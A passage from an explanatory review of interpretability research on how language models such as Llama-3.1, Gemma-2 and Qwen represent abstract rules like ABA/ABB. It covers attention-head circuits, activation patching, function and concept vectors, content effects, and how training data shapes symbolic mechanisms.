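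How much passing the test would show also depends on where the replacement activations come from. If they came from matching prompts with the opposite rule, everything that ABA and ABB share would stay in place, including the model's recognition that "^" separates items. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but that the resulting circuits were less complete. Showing that the heads do the whole task would require replacements from text without the ABA layout. The test would also have to specify whether the MLPs count as part of the circuit.

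A sufficient circuit might not be the only one. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al.) found that Llama 3 models contain several small sets of heads that are each sufficient for the same task, and that a head's contribution depends on which other heads are active. The random ablations suggest some redundancy for ABA and ABB too. Ablating a random half of the heads should remove about half of the top-ranked ones, but the probability of the correct answer stayed above zero until almost all the heads were ablated.

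### Thirteen models

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching experiments on 12 more open models. Together with Llama-3.1 70B, they cover four families:

| Family | Sizes tested (parameters) | Accuracy with ten examples | Head types found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million, 335 million, 774 million, 1.5 billion | poor | symbolic induction and retrieval; almost no symbol abstraction |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 and 27 billion | nearly perfect | all three |
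| Qwen2.5 | 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion | nearly perfect | all three |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 and 70 billion | nearly perfect | all three |

The researchers measured accuracy on 500 prompts per rule and used ten examples per prompt for the patching. In all nine models outside the GPT-2 family, the three types of head appeared in the expected order, from early layers to late ones. In the GPT-2 models, a few weak symbol abstraction heads passed the test for ABA, but none passed it for ABB.

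They suggest that the mechanisms may emerge only above a certain model size or amount of training data. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the GPT-2 models are the smallest of the 13 and also learned from far less text. They date from 2019, while the other families date from 2024, and they differ in parts of their design, such as how they represent position. Size alone seems an unlikely explanation, since the largest GPT-2 model is not much smaller than Gemma-2 2B, but data or design could still explain the difference.

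Comparisons within model families reveal little about how large a model must be to have this ability. All four GPT-2 models, which range from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, failed, so increasing size within that range was not enough on their training data. All the models in the other families succeeded, so they don't show the minimum size either. Finding it would require models of different sizes trained on the same text, including some small enough to fail.

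Li and Webb found symbol abstraction heads in a small transformer with the same configuration as the smallest GPT-2 model, 12 layers of 12 heads. This design can therefore support such heads, at least in a model trained only on the ABA and ABB task. GPT-2 was trained on general text, so it had to learn to predict much more than these patterns.

If GPT-2 has almost no symbol abstraction heads, it is unclear what its symbolic induction heads work on. Many heads might each write too little of the variable to pass the test, or the MLPs might write it. The heads at the final position might also respond only to immediate repetition, which patching alone can't rule out. In Llama-3.1 70B, the attention patterns and similarity analysis are stronger evidence that the heads handle variables, but Yang and colleagues did not report these analyses for the other 12 models. For those models, "all three types"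 means that heads with the right causal effects exist at the right positions.

### Letter strings and word pairs

ABA and ABB need only a test of whether two items are the same. To see whether the three stages extend to other relations, Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 70B two kinds of analogy. In the first, one letter of a string changes to the next or the previous letter of the alphabet:

```
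Successor                 Predecessor
[i j k] [i j l]           [j k l] [i k l]
[b c d] [b c e]           [c d e] [b d e]
[w x y] [ ?               [x y z] [ ?
```

The answers are "w x z" and "w y z". With two examples, the model got all three letters right on 99.2% of successor problems and 82.0% of predecessor problems.

The second kind used words with similar or opposite meanings:

```
Synonym                   Antonym
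impoverished : poor       rich : poor
courageous : brave        fearful : brave
lazy : ?                  energetic : ?
```

The answer to both is "idle". A word can have many synonyms, so Yang and colleagues counted the model as correct if it preferred "idle" to "active", the answer the wrong relation would give. It was correct on 77.0% of synonym problems and 88.4% of antonym problems, compared with 50% for guessing.

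Like the ABA and ABB prompts, both tasks use different relations that produce the same letter or word. In the word problems, "poor" completes the first line of both prompts, so patching at "poor" from the synonym prompt into the antonym prompt changes the relation but not the word. If a head carries the relation, patching it should move the answer to the antonym problem from "idle" towards "active".

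In both tasks, heads with the expected effects appeared in early layers at the finished examples, in middle layers at the positions where the model has to answer, and in late layers when the patch changed the answer but not the relation. But the early effects were small for the word problems. The highest score among the symbol abstraction heads was about 0.06 for antonyms and 0.14 for synonyms, judging by the plots' colour scales, compared with about 0.5 for ABA and ABB.

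The order of the stages is also weak evidence for symbol processing, because any mechanism would have to extract the relation from the examples before using it at the final position. A transformer passes information only upwards through its layers, so the effects at the examples have to start in lower layers. The more specific prediction, that the relation affects the final position in earlier layers than the answer does, held in both tasks.

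It is less clear what the variables would be. In the ABA task, "iac" is A because it repeats the first item. In "rich : poor", neither word repeats anything, so an early head that marks "poor" as an antonym would have to draw on the meanings of both words. Yang and colleagues note that the match between queries and keys could cover relations other than sameness. They did not report attention patterns or similarity analyses for these tasks, so it is unknown whether the early heads work this way.

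### The same heads or the same plan

Two programs can follow the same plan because they call the same subroutine, or because each contains its own code for it. Similarly, a model could use one set of heads for every abstract relation or a different set for each. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' scores across relations and tasks:

| Comparison | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
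|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Successor and predecessor | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Antonym and synonym | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
| Identity rules and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Word problems and letter strings | 0.08 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Word problems and identity rules | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |

The first three rows compare two relations within one task, and the last three compare different tasks. If the same heads did the same job everywhere, all the correlations would be high. They are moderate to high within the first two tasks, but much lower between tasks. Symbol abstraction scores on the word problems are almost unrelated to those on either of the other tasks, and the same is true of the retrieval scores.

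Yang and colleagues conclude that the tasks share a high-level strategy but some heads specialise, and they add in their conference slides that different tasks may use different heads. The evidence therefore favours a shared strategy over a single general-purpose circuit. The ablation results for ABA and ABB may not apply to antonyms, because Llama-3.1 70B may need different heads for that task.

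The −0.63 correlation for antonyms and synonyms may come from heads at the final position that simply pass on the meaning of the query word. The output of such a head would be close to "energetic" in the antonym prompt and to "lazy" in the synonym prompt. Patching the "energetic" output into the synonym prompt would move the answer from "idle" towards "active", as the hypothesis predicts, so the score would be positive. Patching the "lazy" output into the antonym prompt would move the answer back towards "idle", so the score would be negative. These heads would therefore produce a negative correlation without carrying any information about the relation. Averaging the two directions helps to cancel such effects in the ABA task, but Yang and colleagues reported antonyms and synonyms separately. Some of the heads that passed for only one relation may therefore not be symbolic induction heads.

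Two tasks can share a few heads even when their head scores correlate weakly. Most heads score near zero, where differences are mostly noise, so the correlation partly reflects heads that do nothing for either task. Wessel compared the highest-scoring heads instead and found more overlap in Gemma 2-2B. L14H0 (head 0 of layer 14) had the highest symbolic induction score for both identity rules and letter strings, and L18H6 had the highest retrieval score for both. The symbol abstraction heads differed between the tasks. This pattern makes sense because recognising a repeated token and recognising the next letter of the alphabet require different comparisons, while later stages may be able to use the results similarly.

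### From one example to ten

Most of the evidence from Llama-3.1 70B comes from prompts with two examples, which are enough for the model to do well. Smaller models need more, which let Wessel study how the circuit changes as a model improves. Gemma 2-2B completes 17% of ABA prompts correctly with one example, 93% with four and 99% with ten. She also studied Llama 3.1-8B, which gets 60% right with one example, and Qwen 3-4B, which gets 27%.

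More examples might bring in new heads, switch on a whole stage at once, or make the same heads more effective. Wessel repeated the patching tests with one, two, four and ten examples and found mostly the last. In Gemma 2-2B, the ABB score of the leading symbolic induction head rose from 0.9 to 7.4, about eight times as high. The ranking changed much less. The next table shows how many of the top five heads stayed in the top five at all four numbers of examples:

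| Model | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Two random sets of five heads from Gemma 2-2B would share 0.12 heads on average, so this overlap is far greater than chance. Qwen 3-4B is less stable, although its sets of top ten heads overlap more. Its scores also don't always rise with more examples. Its leading symbolic induction head scored 2.20 with one example, 3.51 with two and 1.67 with ten. Wessel suggests that the effect may spread over more heads in this model as examples are added.

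The increase in scores is partly hard to interpret because the causal mediation score has no fixed maximum. If ten examples make a model more confident in "ks", swapping the rule must reverse a larger gap, so a head's score can rise even if its share of the effect stays the same. For symbol abstraction heads, the size of the patch also grows with the number of examples. Wessel patched the last item of every finished line, so the patch covers one position with one example and ten positions with ten.

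She also says that the circuit is detectable when Gemma 2-2B is right only 17% of the time. But she calculated the scores only from prompts that the model answered correctly. With one example, the scores therefore describe a minority of prompts, and the heads may contribute much less when the model fails. Giving the circuit a stronger signal tests whether it can work on the other prompts.

### Patching from ten examples to one or none

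Wessel copied activations from a run with ten examples into a run with one. The two prompts followed the same rule and had the same unfinished line, and the single example was also the last of the ten. She patched symbol abstraction heads at the last item of the finished line, and the other two types of head at the final position. Patching all three types raised ABA accuracy in Gemma 2-2B from 17% to 88%, and ABB accuracy from 57% to 93%.

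When the receiving prompt was just "ks ^ ixe ^", with no finished line, she could patch only the symbolic induction and retrieval heads, 16 of the 208 heads in Gemma 2-2B. ABB accuracy rose from 8% to 73%, an even larger gain than the rise from 1% to 56% on ABA. The same prompt led to "ks" after a patch from an ABA run and to "ixe" after one from an ABB run. The ABA results for all three models are:

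| Heads patched | Gemma, one example | Gemma, none | Llama, one example | Llama, none | Qwen, one example | Qwen, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 1% | 60% | 3% | 27% | 0% |
| Symbol abstraction | 20% | – | 82% | – | 57% | – |
| Symbolic induction | 71% | 31% | 83% | 36% | 83% | 7% |
| Retrieval | 67% | 18% | 85% | 48% | 86% | 16% |
| All available types | 88% | 56% | 95% | 72% | 96% | 44% |
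| Random other heads | 9% | 0.5% | 67% | 5% | 30% | 0% |

The last row is a control in which Wessel patched the same number of heads from outside the circuit. Accuracy stayed close to the unpatched figure or fell below it, so copying the activity of arbitrary heads from a ten-example run doesn't help much.

A second control is needed because the two runs share their unfinished line. The retrieval heads in the ten-example run have already fetched "ks", so patching them may just copy the answer across. Wessel argues that copying would have raised accuracy to 99%, the level the model reaches with ten examples, but a partial copy could also produce 67% or 88%. Ruling this out requires a ten-example run whose examples and unfinished line use different tokens from the run being patched. She tested this only for the symbolic induction heads, where much of the improvement remained. The rise from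 17% to 71% with those heads alone is therefore better evidence that the patch transfers a rule than the 88% for all three types.

Copying the outputs of symbol abstraction heads helped Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B considerably but Gemma 2-2B hardly at all. Gemma may already mark the variable well enough with a single example and be weak at the later step of carrying it to the final position. Alternatively, the copied outputs may be too weak to matter at one position, since the model normally combines ten positions.

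### Whether examples amplify a circuit

Wessel concludes that examples mainly amplify a latent circuit that already exists in the model's weights. In a literal sense, any computation a prompt sets off already exists in the weights, because they don't change while the model reads the prompt. Her results support the more specific claim that a model uses largely the same heads with one example as with ten. They also show that the later stages can turn a rule into an answer without any examples, which agrees with her function-vector experiment.

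The word "amplify" describes the change from one example to ten better than the change from none to one. The prompt "ks ^ ixe ^" follows no rule, so A and B have no weak signal to strengthen, and the patch has to supply the rule. Her description of examples as input to the circuit is consistent with this. Patching copies in the finished signal, so it leaves unexplained how the model combines ten examples into a stronger signal than one.

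She notes that her method misses components that support both rules, and thinks this probably explains why patching reaches 88% rather than 99%. She also notes that the task is simple, and leaves open whether the same account holds for richer kinds of reasoning.

She did find that scores on letter strings grew with more examples, but she tested letter strings only in Gemma 2-2B and did not try patching from prompts with ten examples into prompts with fewer. With two examples, the model solved so few predecessor problems that only four usable pairs remained for one of the patching conditions. The symbol abstraction score of one head, L8H2, was 0.05 with one example, 0.59 with two and 2.39 with ten, when it became the strongest head of its type. Because its score started near zero, this looks more like a head joining the circuit than the amplification of one already in it.

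## How abstract the variables are

Yang and colleagues require a variable's representation to stay the same whatever its filler is. Computer programs meet this requirement exactly, because a variable's name contains nothing about its contents. A neural network might meet it only partly. For example, the output of a symbol abstraction head could mostly represent the variable A but keep a trace of its filler, "iac".

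### Traces of the token

Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts and found traces of specific tokens. The similarity tables for symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads show the large blocks predicted for variables, but also thin diagonal bands that mark shared tokens. The table for retrieval heads consists mostly of these bands, as expected if those heads output tokens.

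In the symbolic induction heads, the trace is larger than the published figures suggest. Their outputs correlate at only 0.03 with the token pattern, compared with 0.69 for the variable pattern, but just 80 of the 12,720 pairs of prompts share an answer. Each of these pairs consists of an ABA prompt and an ABB prompt, so the variables differ. When a predicted pattern simply marks some pairs as similar and the rest as different, the correlation works out as:

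```
correlation = (average similarity of marked pairs − average of the rest) × √( p × (1 − p) ) / SD
```

Here *p* is the share of pairs that the pattern marks, and SD is the standard deviation of all the similarities. About half of the pairs share a variable, so a correlation of 0.69 means sharing a variable raises similarity by about 1.4 standard deviations. For the answer token, *p* is 0.006, and a correlation of 0.03 means the 80 pairs that share an answer are about 0.4 standard deviations above the average. Pairs with different variables are normally about 0.7 standard deviations below the average, so sharing an answer raises similarity by about 1.1 standard deviations, roughly three-quarters of the effect of sharing a variable. The prompts in these pairs also share all their other tokens, so this increase may not come from the answer alone.

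Part of the token effect for symbol abstraction heads would appear in any head. The ABA/ks and ABA/ixe prompts are identical until the last line, so every head in the model has exactly the same output at the third items in both prompts. A third of the pairs that share a third item match for this reason, so they provide no evidence about symbol abstraction heads.

### A decoder tested on new tokens

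A trace of the token doesn't rule out an invariant variable, because a vector can hold both in separate directions:

```
output = variable part + token part
```

A later layer could then read the variable part and ignore the rest. Similarity analysis compares whole vectors, so it can't show whether the variable part stays constant.

To check this, Yang and colleagues trained a linear decoder, which multiplies a head's output by learned weights to decide between A and B. For each rule, they used 200 prompts for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing, and the test prompts shared no tokens with the training prompts. The decoder was right 98.6% of the time on the outputs of symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% on those of symbolic induction heads, compared with 50% for guessing. A decoder that relied on the token part would have failed on new tokens, so some direction in these outputs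 separates A from B whatever the filler is.

The decoder's accuracy, like the patching results, could reflect a marker for immediate repetition instead of a variable. Yang and colleagues also don't report decoding accuracy for heads outside the circuit, so it is unclear whether the result is specific to these heads.

The model does not necessarily use the information that a decoder finds. The decoder is trained to tell the rules apart, while later heads read the residual stream through their own query, key and value matrices. Those matrices may respond to a different direction, or to the token part as well. One could test this by erasing only the decoder's direction from the outputs and checking whether the model can still complete the prompts. Yang and colleagues patched whole outputs, which changes the variable part and the token part together.

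Some evidence from word tasks suggests that a model can represent a relation correctly and still give the wrong answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found heads in Llama-3.1 whose outputs encoded the relation a prompt demonstrated, such as "antonym". These outputs sometimes encoded the right relation on prompts that the model got wrong. The model may still have used this information, since it could represent the task as giving an antonym and then pick the wrong word.

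### Patching between prompts with different tokens

Wessel tested more directly whether the model can use a variable that comes from other tokens. In Yang and colleagues' patching experiments on the rule, both prompts contained the same tokens, so a leftover trace of "ks" would have arrived in a prompt that also contained "ks". Wessel instead copied the outputs of symbolic induction heads from a ten-example prompt with the same rule but none of the same tokens. The table shows accuracy when the receiving prompt had one example, and how much of the improvement survived the change of tokens:

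| Model and rule | Unpatched | Patched, same tokens | Patched, different tokens | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABA | 59.5% | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABB | 66.5% | 82.5% | 81% | 91% |
| Gemma 2-2B, ABA | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54% | 69% |
| Gemma 2-2B, ABB | 57% | 84% | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABA | 27% | 82.5% | 56% | 52% |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABB | 55% | 86% | 68.5% | 44% |

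In Llama 3.1-8B, whether the tokens were the same or different made almost no difference. This was also true when the receiving prompt had no examples, where ABA accuracy reached 35.5% with the same tokens and 38.5% with different ones. With 200 prompts per condition, a three-point gap could be due to chance. Some of Llama's improvement with one example may not be specific to these heads, because patching random heads also raised its ABA accuracy somewhat.

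Gemma and Qwen lost part of the improvement, and Wessel suggests that their heads add a token-specific component to the abstract one. The loss could arise because the patch carries a trace of "ks" that helps the model find the answer when the prompts share their last line, or because it carries a trace of an absent token that interferes when the tokens differ. Patching from a prompt that shares only the last line, or only the finished example, would help separate these effects. Llama 3.1-8B is the largest of the three models, but the models come from different families, so the comparison can't show that larger models have more abstract variables.

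For symbol abstraction heads, which Wessel didn't test in this way, the evidence of invariance is still the similarity analysis and the decoder.

### Changing the format

All of these tests keep the layout of the prompt and change only the tokens. A more general representation of a rule would also stay the same when the layout changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied this for seven relations between words, including antonym, synonym, cause and effect, and singular and plural. They presented each relation in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran the resulting 1,050 prompts through two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models.

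They selected heads for function vectors with a patching method like that of Todd and colleagues. For what they call concept vectors, they used similarity analysis to find heads whose outputs were alike whenever two prompts showed the same relation, regardless of format. Both kinds of vector are sums of the outputs of the top-ranked heads.

The two methods picked almost entirely different heads in Llama-3.1 70B, where the top 20 lists had no heads in common and the top 100 lists shared six. The lists overlapped more in Llama-3.1 8B, where the top 100 lists shared 28 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

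The function vectors depended heavily on prompt format. Even for the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, although they retained some information about the format.

To see what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues gave the models three antonym pairs followed by two English words with their French translations, and then a new English word. Without intervention, Llama-3.1 70B tended to translate. For "salty", it gave the start of the French word a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. They then added an antonym vector at the last position. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points:

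| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". Answers in the multiple-choice prompts begin with the opening bracket. The function vector therefore carried the format as well as the relation, while the concept vector led to "sweet" each time. In another experiment, concept vectors from English prompts made the model give Spanish antonyms when the surrounding prompt was in Spanish.

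But concept vectors had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. Patching between formats also revealed no causal role for the concept heads, from which these vectors are built. In all six combinations of source and target format, the five heads with the largest effects included at least one of the top five function-vector heads and none of the top five concept heads. The heads that represent the relation most consistently are not the ones that mainly drive the answer, so the difference between decoding and use is clearer here than in the earlier study.

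### What this means for symbolic induction heads

On ABA and ABB prompts, the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors. If those function vectors also depend on format, the model might represent A one way in lines separated by "^" and another way in a different layout. The result for word relations suggests this but doesn't establish it. The heads that Opiełka and colleagues studied may not be the ones that handle ABA, because symbolic induction scores on identity rules and word problems correlate only modestly in Llama-3.1 70B.

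Format dependence is also compatible with everything Yang and colleagues found. Their requirement concerns fillers, and function vectors can be stable across fillers while varying with format. Within multiple-choice prompts, for example, the heads that mattered in all three formats grouped prompts by relation even though the words differed. A variable in a computer program can exist only inside one function. If the A in "^" prompts is similarly local, it still counts as a variable, but a less general one than "the item that came first" in any layout.

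Opiełka and colleagues go further and argue that concept vectors have both properties that Yang and colleagues require of symbols, invariance and indirection, while function vectors store content directly. The table supports this only in part. The opening bracket is a specific token, so that vector does seem to contain content. But "su" and "dou" are answers to "salty" specifically, and the function vector was an average over prompts about other words. It must have supplied something closer to an instruction, like "give the antonym, in French", than to a stored answer, and left the model to find the word.

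Neither group has run the obvious next experiment, which is to present ABA and ABB in a second format, such as multiple choice with "ks" and "ixe" as options, and compare the heads' outputs between the two formats.

There is already some evidence against a general representation for letter strings. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that represent "next" or "previous" the same way across weekdays, months, letters, numbers and arbitrary sequences. On a scale of how closely a head's outputs group by concept, no head scored above 0.16 for these concepts, whereas the best head for verbal relations scored 0.75. Llama-3.1 70B still got 98% of the questions about familiar lists right, so it doesn't need a shared representation of "next" to answer them.

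The model did much worse on letter strings when the alphabet was rearranged, even though the prompt showed the new order. With one example, accuracy fell from 35% on the normal alphabet to 10% with the mildest rearrangement and to zero with the two strongest. The heads that Yang and colleagues found for letter strings may therefore represent "the next letter of the alphabet" rather than "the next item". But the method would not detect a nonlinear representation, and the low accuracy could have other causes.

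### Familiar content

People's reasoning isn't fully abstract either. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason described in 1968, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose D, but many then choose 3 instead of 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Psychologists call this difference in performance a content effect, because the logic is the same in both versions.

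Language models show this effect too. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested people and five models of that period, including GPT-3.5, on three kinds of problem. One was judging whether a conclusion follows from two statements. People and all the models were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones, and they tended to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. On Wason's task, people and three of the models did significantly better with realistic rules, and the other two models showed a weaker trend. On simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, content had no significant effect on accuracy, though it affected the models' confidence.

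Those models are now outdated, but researchers still measure the effect in newer ones. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that tested systems on 960 such arguments and lowered their scores if believability influenced their answers.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the token information left in the heads' outputs might cause content effects, but leave this to future work. If later layers use the token part of an output as well as the variable part, the answer would depend partly on the filler. Familiar words could expose this problem, which gibberish items largely hide. For instance, after two ABB examples, a model might complete "day ^ night ^ ?" with "day" instead of "night".

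An error on that prompt wouldn't show that the variables were at fault, because another part of the model could favour "day" for its association with "night" while the symbolic induction heads still output a clean B. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* describes an earlier analysis of logical arguments that fits this alternative better. That analysis found a circuit for the reasoning and traced the influence of belief to additional attention heads.

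Removing the token part from the symbolic induction heads' outputs would test Yang and colleagues' suggestion that this part causes the content effect. If it does, the preference for "day" should weaken and the model should still follow the rule on gibberish. Given Lampinen and colleagues' result on simple comparisons, a task as easy as ABB might show the effect only in the model's confidence, so it would help to measure the logits of "day" and "night" as well as accuracy.

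## How training produces these mechanisms

Llama-3.1 70B learned from so much varied text that it is hard to tell which features of it produced these heads. To find out what the heads depend on, Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on only ABA and ABB prompts, and varied the training data and the architecture. Their standard model had the same architecture as the smallest GPT-2, in which Yang and colleagues had found almost no symbol abstraction heads.

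Each prompt contains one finished example and the two items of the query example, without separators. With the items of the running example, the prompts look like this:

```
ABA:   iac ilege iac ks ixe   →  ks
ABB:   ilege iac iac ks ixe   →  ixe
```

Li and Webb drew four different tokens at random for every prompt, so in the standard version no token gives away the rule.

### The role swap

The third token is "iac" in both prompts, but it plays role A in one and role B in the other. To isolate what the model adds for the role, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. The tokens contribute equally to both averages, so the difference between the averages reflects only the role. They then changed the activation in a new ABA prompt:

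```
new activation at "iac" = old activation − average for ABA + average for ABB
```

If the old activation is roughly "iac" plus A, the new one is roughly "iac" plus B. The tokens in the prompt stay the same, but the model should now treat the finished example as ABB and answer "ixe" instead of "ks". The flip rate is the share of test prompts on which the model gives exactly the answer the opposite rule requires. A model that lost the rule and guessed between "ks" and "ixe" would score about 50%, so only a rate well above that shows that the swap conveys the other rule.

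Li and Webb made the change after every layer at once. Because the residual stream carries each addition forward, later layers may receive the new role several times. This could make the swap stronger than a simple replacement, and the flip rate could overstate how much the model normally relies on this signal.

### Varied data and the late rise in flip rate

The flip rate depended heavily on the training data:

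| What Li and Webb varied | From | To | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | 100,000 or more | near 0% → 100% |
| Share of tokens that play only one role | none | all | 98% → near 0% |
| Number of tokens in the vocabulary | 50 | 500 or more | 0% → near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 10 | 5% → 95% |

As the vocabulary grows, comparing the tokens becomes much easier than memorizing the examples. With 50 tokens and two rules, only 4,900 different finished examples are possible (50 × 49 × 2). The model trained on two million prompts, so it saw each finished example about 400 times and could memorize which rule each one followed. With 500 tokens there are 499,000 possible examples, and the model saw each one only about four times. With 10,000 tokens there are about 200 million, so it never saw most of them.

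Even with 50 tokens, the model eventually developed the role signal. It reached 95% accuracy on new prompts while its flip rate was still zero, and its flip rate became high only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. Li and Webb say that the model first found a statistical solution and later a symbolic one. They compare this to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and generalises only after much more training. Here, though, accuracy on new prompts was high from the start, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

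This delay probably also explains an apparent contradiction in the table. The flip rate is 5% in the runs with two rules but 98% in the runs where no token is tied to a role, although both use ABA and ABB and, in the published training curves, 100 tokens. The 5% seems to be the rate when the model first reached high accuracy, and the 98% the rate at the end of training on more prompts. If so, a small vocabulary mainly delays the role signal, even though the table makes it look as if the signal never appears.

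The ten rules are also longer than the two, with five items each (such as ABABA and AABBA) instead of the three in ABA and ABB. Longer examples give the model more to compare, so the number of rules may not be the only cause of the higher flip rate.

Li and Webb also trained a much smaller transformer on 50 tokens. It had two layers of two heads each and about half a million parameters, compared with the large model's 86 million. Its flip rate was already 96% when it first reached high accuracy, though it needed more training steps than the large model to reach that accuracy. They suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. Large language models have far more capacity but also train on far more varied data, and Li and Webb leave open which of these matters more in practice.

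### Tokens tied to one role

In ordinary text, many words appear mostly in certain positions. To imitate this, Li and Webb reserved some tokens for role A and others for role B during training. At the highest level of bias, every token was reserved for one role. The model then didn't need to compare tokens, because a third token reserved for role A always meant the pattern was ABA.

The test reversed the groups, so that tokens that had always played A now played B. A model that relies on the shortcut will mistake ABA for ABB. With 100 tokens, accuracy on these reversed prompts fell as the bias increased, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed close to perfect. The flip rate, also measured on reversed prompts, fell from 98% to nearly zero.

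With 10,000 tokens, networks without attention got every reversed prompt right at every level of bias. Li and Webb describe a similar effect of data diversity in transformers. Perfect accuracy is surprising at the highest level of bias, where the network had never seen any token in its new role. But a network could also get these prompts right with another shortcut, choosing the query token from the same group as the third token, which is correct before and after the groups trade roles. At lower levels of bias, this shortcut alone can't solve the training task, because some tokens play both roles and belong to neither group.

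Li and Webb found the same dependence on data in a second task, where a prompt such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" requires the answer "tall". They estimated the binding ID for each pair and swapped it at the last name. The flip rate was 100% when any token could be a name or an attribute, and 44% when each token could be only one or the other. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with all larger vocabularies.

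### Networks without attention

Altabaa and colleagues had built the separation of tokens and relations into the Abstractor. To see whether a network needs any such help from its design, Li and Webb changed the transformer in three ways, one at a time:

- They gave each position its own MLP weights, so the model could not reuse what an MLP learned at one position at another.
- They used one matrix for queries, keys and values.
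- They replaced the inner product of query and key with a small neural network that scores each pair of positions.

The flip rate was 100% for the first two variants and about 90% for the third, which varied more between runs.

Li and Webb then removed attention altogether, leaving a plain MLP that received the vectors of all tokens joined into one long vector. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. With 10,000 tokens, it took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. They conclude that symbolic mechanisms emerge because of the diversity of the data, and that the transformer's design only makes training more efficient.

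The flip rate is a less specific test for the MLP than for the transformer. In the transformer, the swap changes only the third position, so the model has to move the new role from there to the final position. The MLP has no separate streams for different positions, and Li and Webb added the difference to its whole hidden vector at every block. The test shows that the MLP has a direction for the rule that works across tokens, but it doesn't show that the network first computed the role of the third token. They acknowledge that how an MLP implements the mechanism is an open question.

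Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, similarly found that on classification tasks, both MLPs and transformers switched from memorising categories to using the examples in the prompt as the number of categories in training grew, though the MLPs needed somewhat more variety to switch. On tasks from psychology that involve comparing items, such as finding the one that doesn't belong, the MLPs outperformed transformers while using less computation. But the items were points in a continuous space, where a new point can lie close to familiar ones, whereas words in a vocabulary have no such neighbours before training.

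### Tokens the network has never seen

This difference matters because a standard MLP can't generalise to symbols absent from its training data, however much data it has. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues prove this in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023). In their simplest task, a network learns that AA and BB are "same" and AB is "different", and must then classify CC and CD. An MLP has separate input weights for each symbol, so training on A and B doesn't teach it to distinguish CC from CD. Marcus and colleagues made much the same criticism of the network they simulated in 1999.

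Li and Webb's MLP result is consistent with this proof, because their test prompts use new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary. "Ks" may never have appeared with "ixe", but both were in the training data. Yang and colleagues' gibberish items are similar, since they come from each model's vocabulary.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that transformers can learn to classify unseen symbols if the training data are large and diverse enough. Producing an unseen symbol is harder, and transformers with large embeddings fail even to copy one. The ABA rule requires the model to produce such a symbol, because the answer is one of the tokens in the prompt.

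Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found part of the reason. A model has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it calculates a token's logit by comparing this vector with the final activation. Training pushes the output vectors of all unused tokens in nearly the same direction, because none of them is ever the right answer. For plain gradient descent, Lazić and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between two such vectors:

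```
distance after a step ≤ ( 1 − λη + η r² p ) × distance before
```

*λ* is the strength of weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, and *η* is the learning rate. *r* is an upper bound on the length of the final activation, and *p* is the highest probability that the model gives to either unused token during training. Once the model fits its data, *p* is close to zero and the bracket is slightly less than 1. For example, if *λ* = 0.1 and *η* = 0.001, the bracket is about 0.9999, so less than 1% of the original distance remains after 50,000 steps.

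If "ks" and "ixe" were both unused tokens, their output vectors would be almost the same, so a model could work out that the answer is the first item and still be unable to choose between the two tokens. Lazić and colleagues got models to handle unseen variable names in logic problems by combining attention heads that copy tokens directly from the input, more varied symbols in training, and token vectors that were frozen or periodically reset.

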